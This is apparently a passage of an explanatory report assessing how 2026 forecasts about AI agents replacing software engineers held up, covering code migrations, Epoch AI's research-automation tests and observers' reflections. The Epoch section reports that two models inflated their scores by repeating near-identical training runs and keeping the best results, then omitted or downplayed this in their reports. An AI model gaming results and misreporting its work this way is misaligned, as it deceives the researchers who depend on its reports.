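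Many old systems lack such tests. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines in a month, and calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines within months. Sumner's agents exceeded Microsoft's goal, working at about 1.5 million lines a month, so the objection no longer holds for every program. It still applies to a bank whose old software has few tests and whose original programmers have left.

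### Tasks that still needed people

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new method for training models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips to find a better one. It compared the results with a recently published method that the models had never seen.

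By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running times the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable found no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Such scores vary by chance, and if they typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method is useless. Fable's notes described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

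This complicates Hassabis's explanation, because the models had a score to aim for and still failed. Bun's tests showed the agents what was wrong and roughly where, whereas a low training score shows a researcher only that the idea didn't work. Luck could also easily inflate the score, while an agent is much less likely to pass a million checks by chance.

Two newer models had probably seen the published method in training, but neither fully solved the task. Epoch's comparison covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye wrote that progress had been exceptionally fast. Because ordinary programmers rarely need to invent a training method, the result is stronger evidence against the rapid self-improvement Amodei described than against his forecast about software engineers.

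*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished paper's authors rejected both results. The engineering supports Amodei, since programming was no longer what stopped the agents.

Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models in the title, which led its capabilities index. Epoch's staff do research rather than build software for customers, so this too is only indirect evidence about engineers.

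### The forecasts in December

By December 2026, the narrow version of Amodei's forecast had come true at some companies, where models were writing most of the code. For some large, well-tested tasks, agents were also doing most of the work around the code. The "maybe all" part of his forecast had not come true. Engineers directed both of the big rewrites, and in July a named engineer still reviewed every critical change to Claude Code.

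It's harder to say whether models did most of the whole job at ordinary companies. If they did half of it unaided, the same staff could deliver about twice as much. The early users at Microsoft merged 24% more pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by about 30%. Both figures are far below a doubling, but the data come mostly from before Fable 5. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

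In February, Boris Cherny made a riskier forecast, that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). With less than four weeks of the year left, companies still had software engineers, including the ones who ran these rewrites.

A job title can survive while companies hire fewer people, especially beginners. The big rewrites are weak evidence about hiring, because they didn't replace work that engineers would otherwise have done. Sumner wrote that his team would never have ported Bun by hand, and GitHub said it couldn't have afforded its rewrite before agents. But a company that uses agents for routine fixes it used to give to junior programmers might hire fewer juniors, or it might hire more because each can now do more. Even a clear fall in hiring would not prove that agents caused it, since software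 companies were already under pressure from slower growth and falling share prices.

### How observers looked back

In May, *November Inflection*, the essay on Martin Fowler's website, gave some credit to the Christmas break as well as to Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, because people who had been too busy with their jobs could use the break to try the new models.

By November 2026, Willison saw Opus 4.5 as the first of three turning points in twelve months. The second was Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, became unavailable after three days because of American export controls, and returned on 1 July. He wrote that such models can solve a problem by brute force if the user sets a goal and provides the right tools. For example, he gave two of Anthropic's newer models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

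The third was a rapid improvement in 3D modelling and games during the autumn. In August, Willison had models build games that looked good but soon became dull. In a September talk, he used this to reassure people that humans still had a role. He then told Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games a lot more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

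No automatic test can confirm that a game is fun, so this is some evidence that agents were improving at work without a clear measure of success. But Willison was judging his own game, and he had also changed his mind about Opus 4.5 after more use. He was still unsure whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth turning point. In his experience, it could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe.
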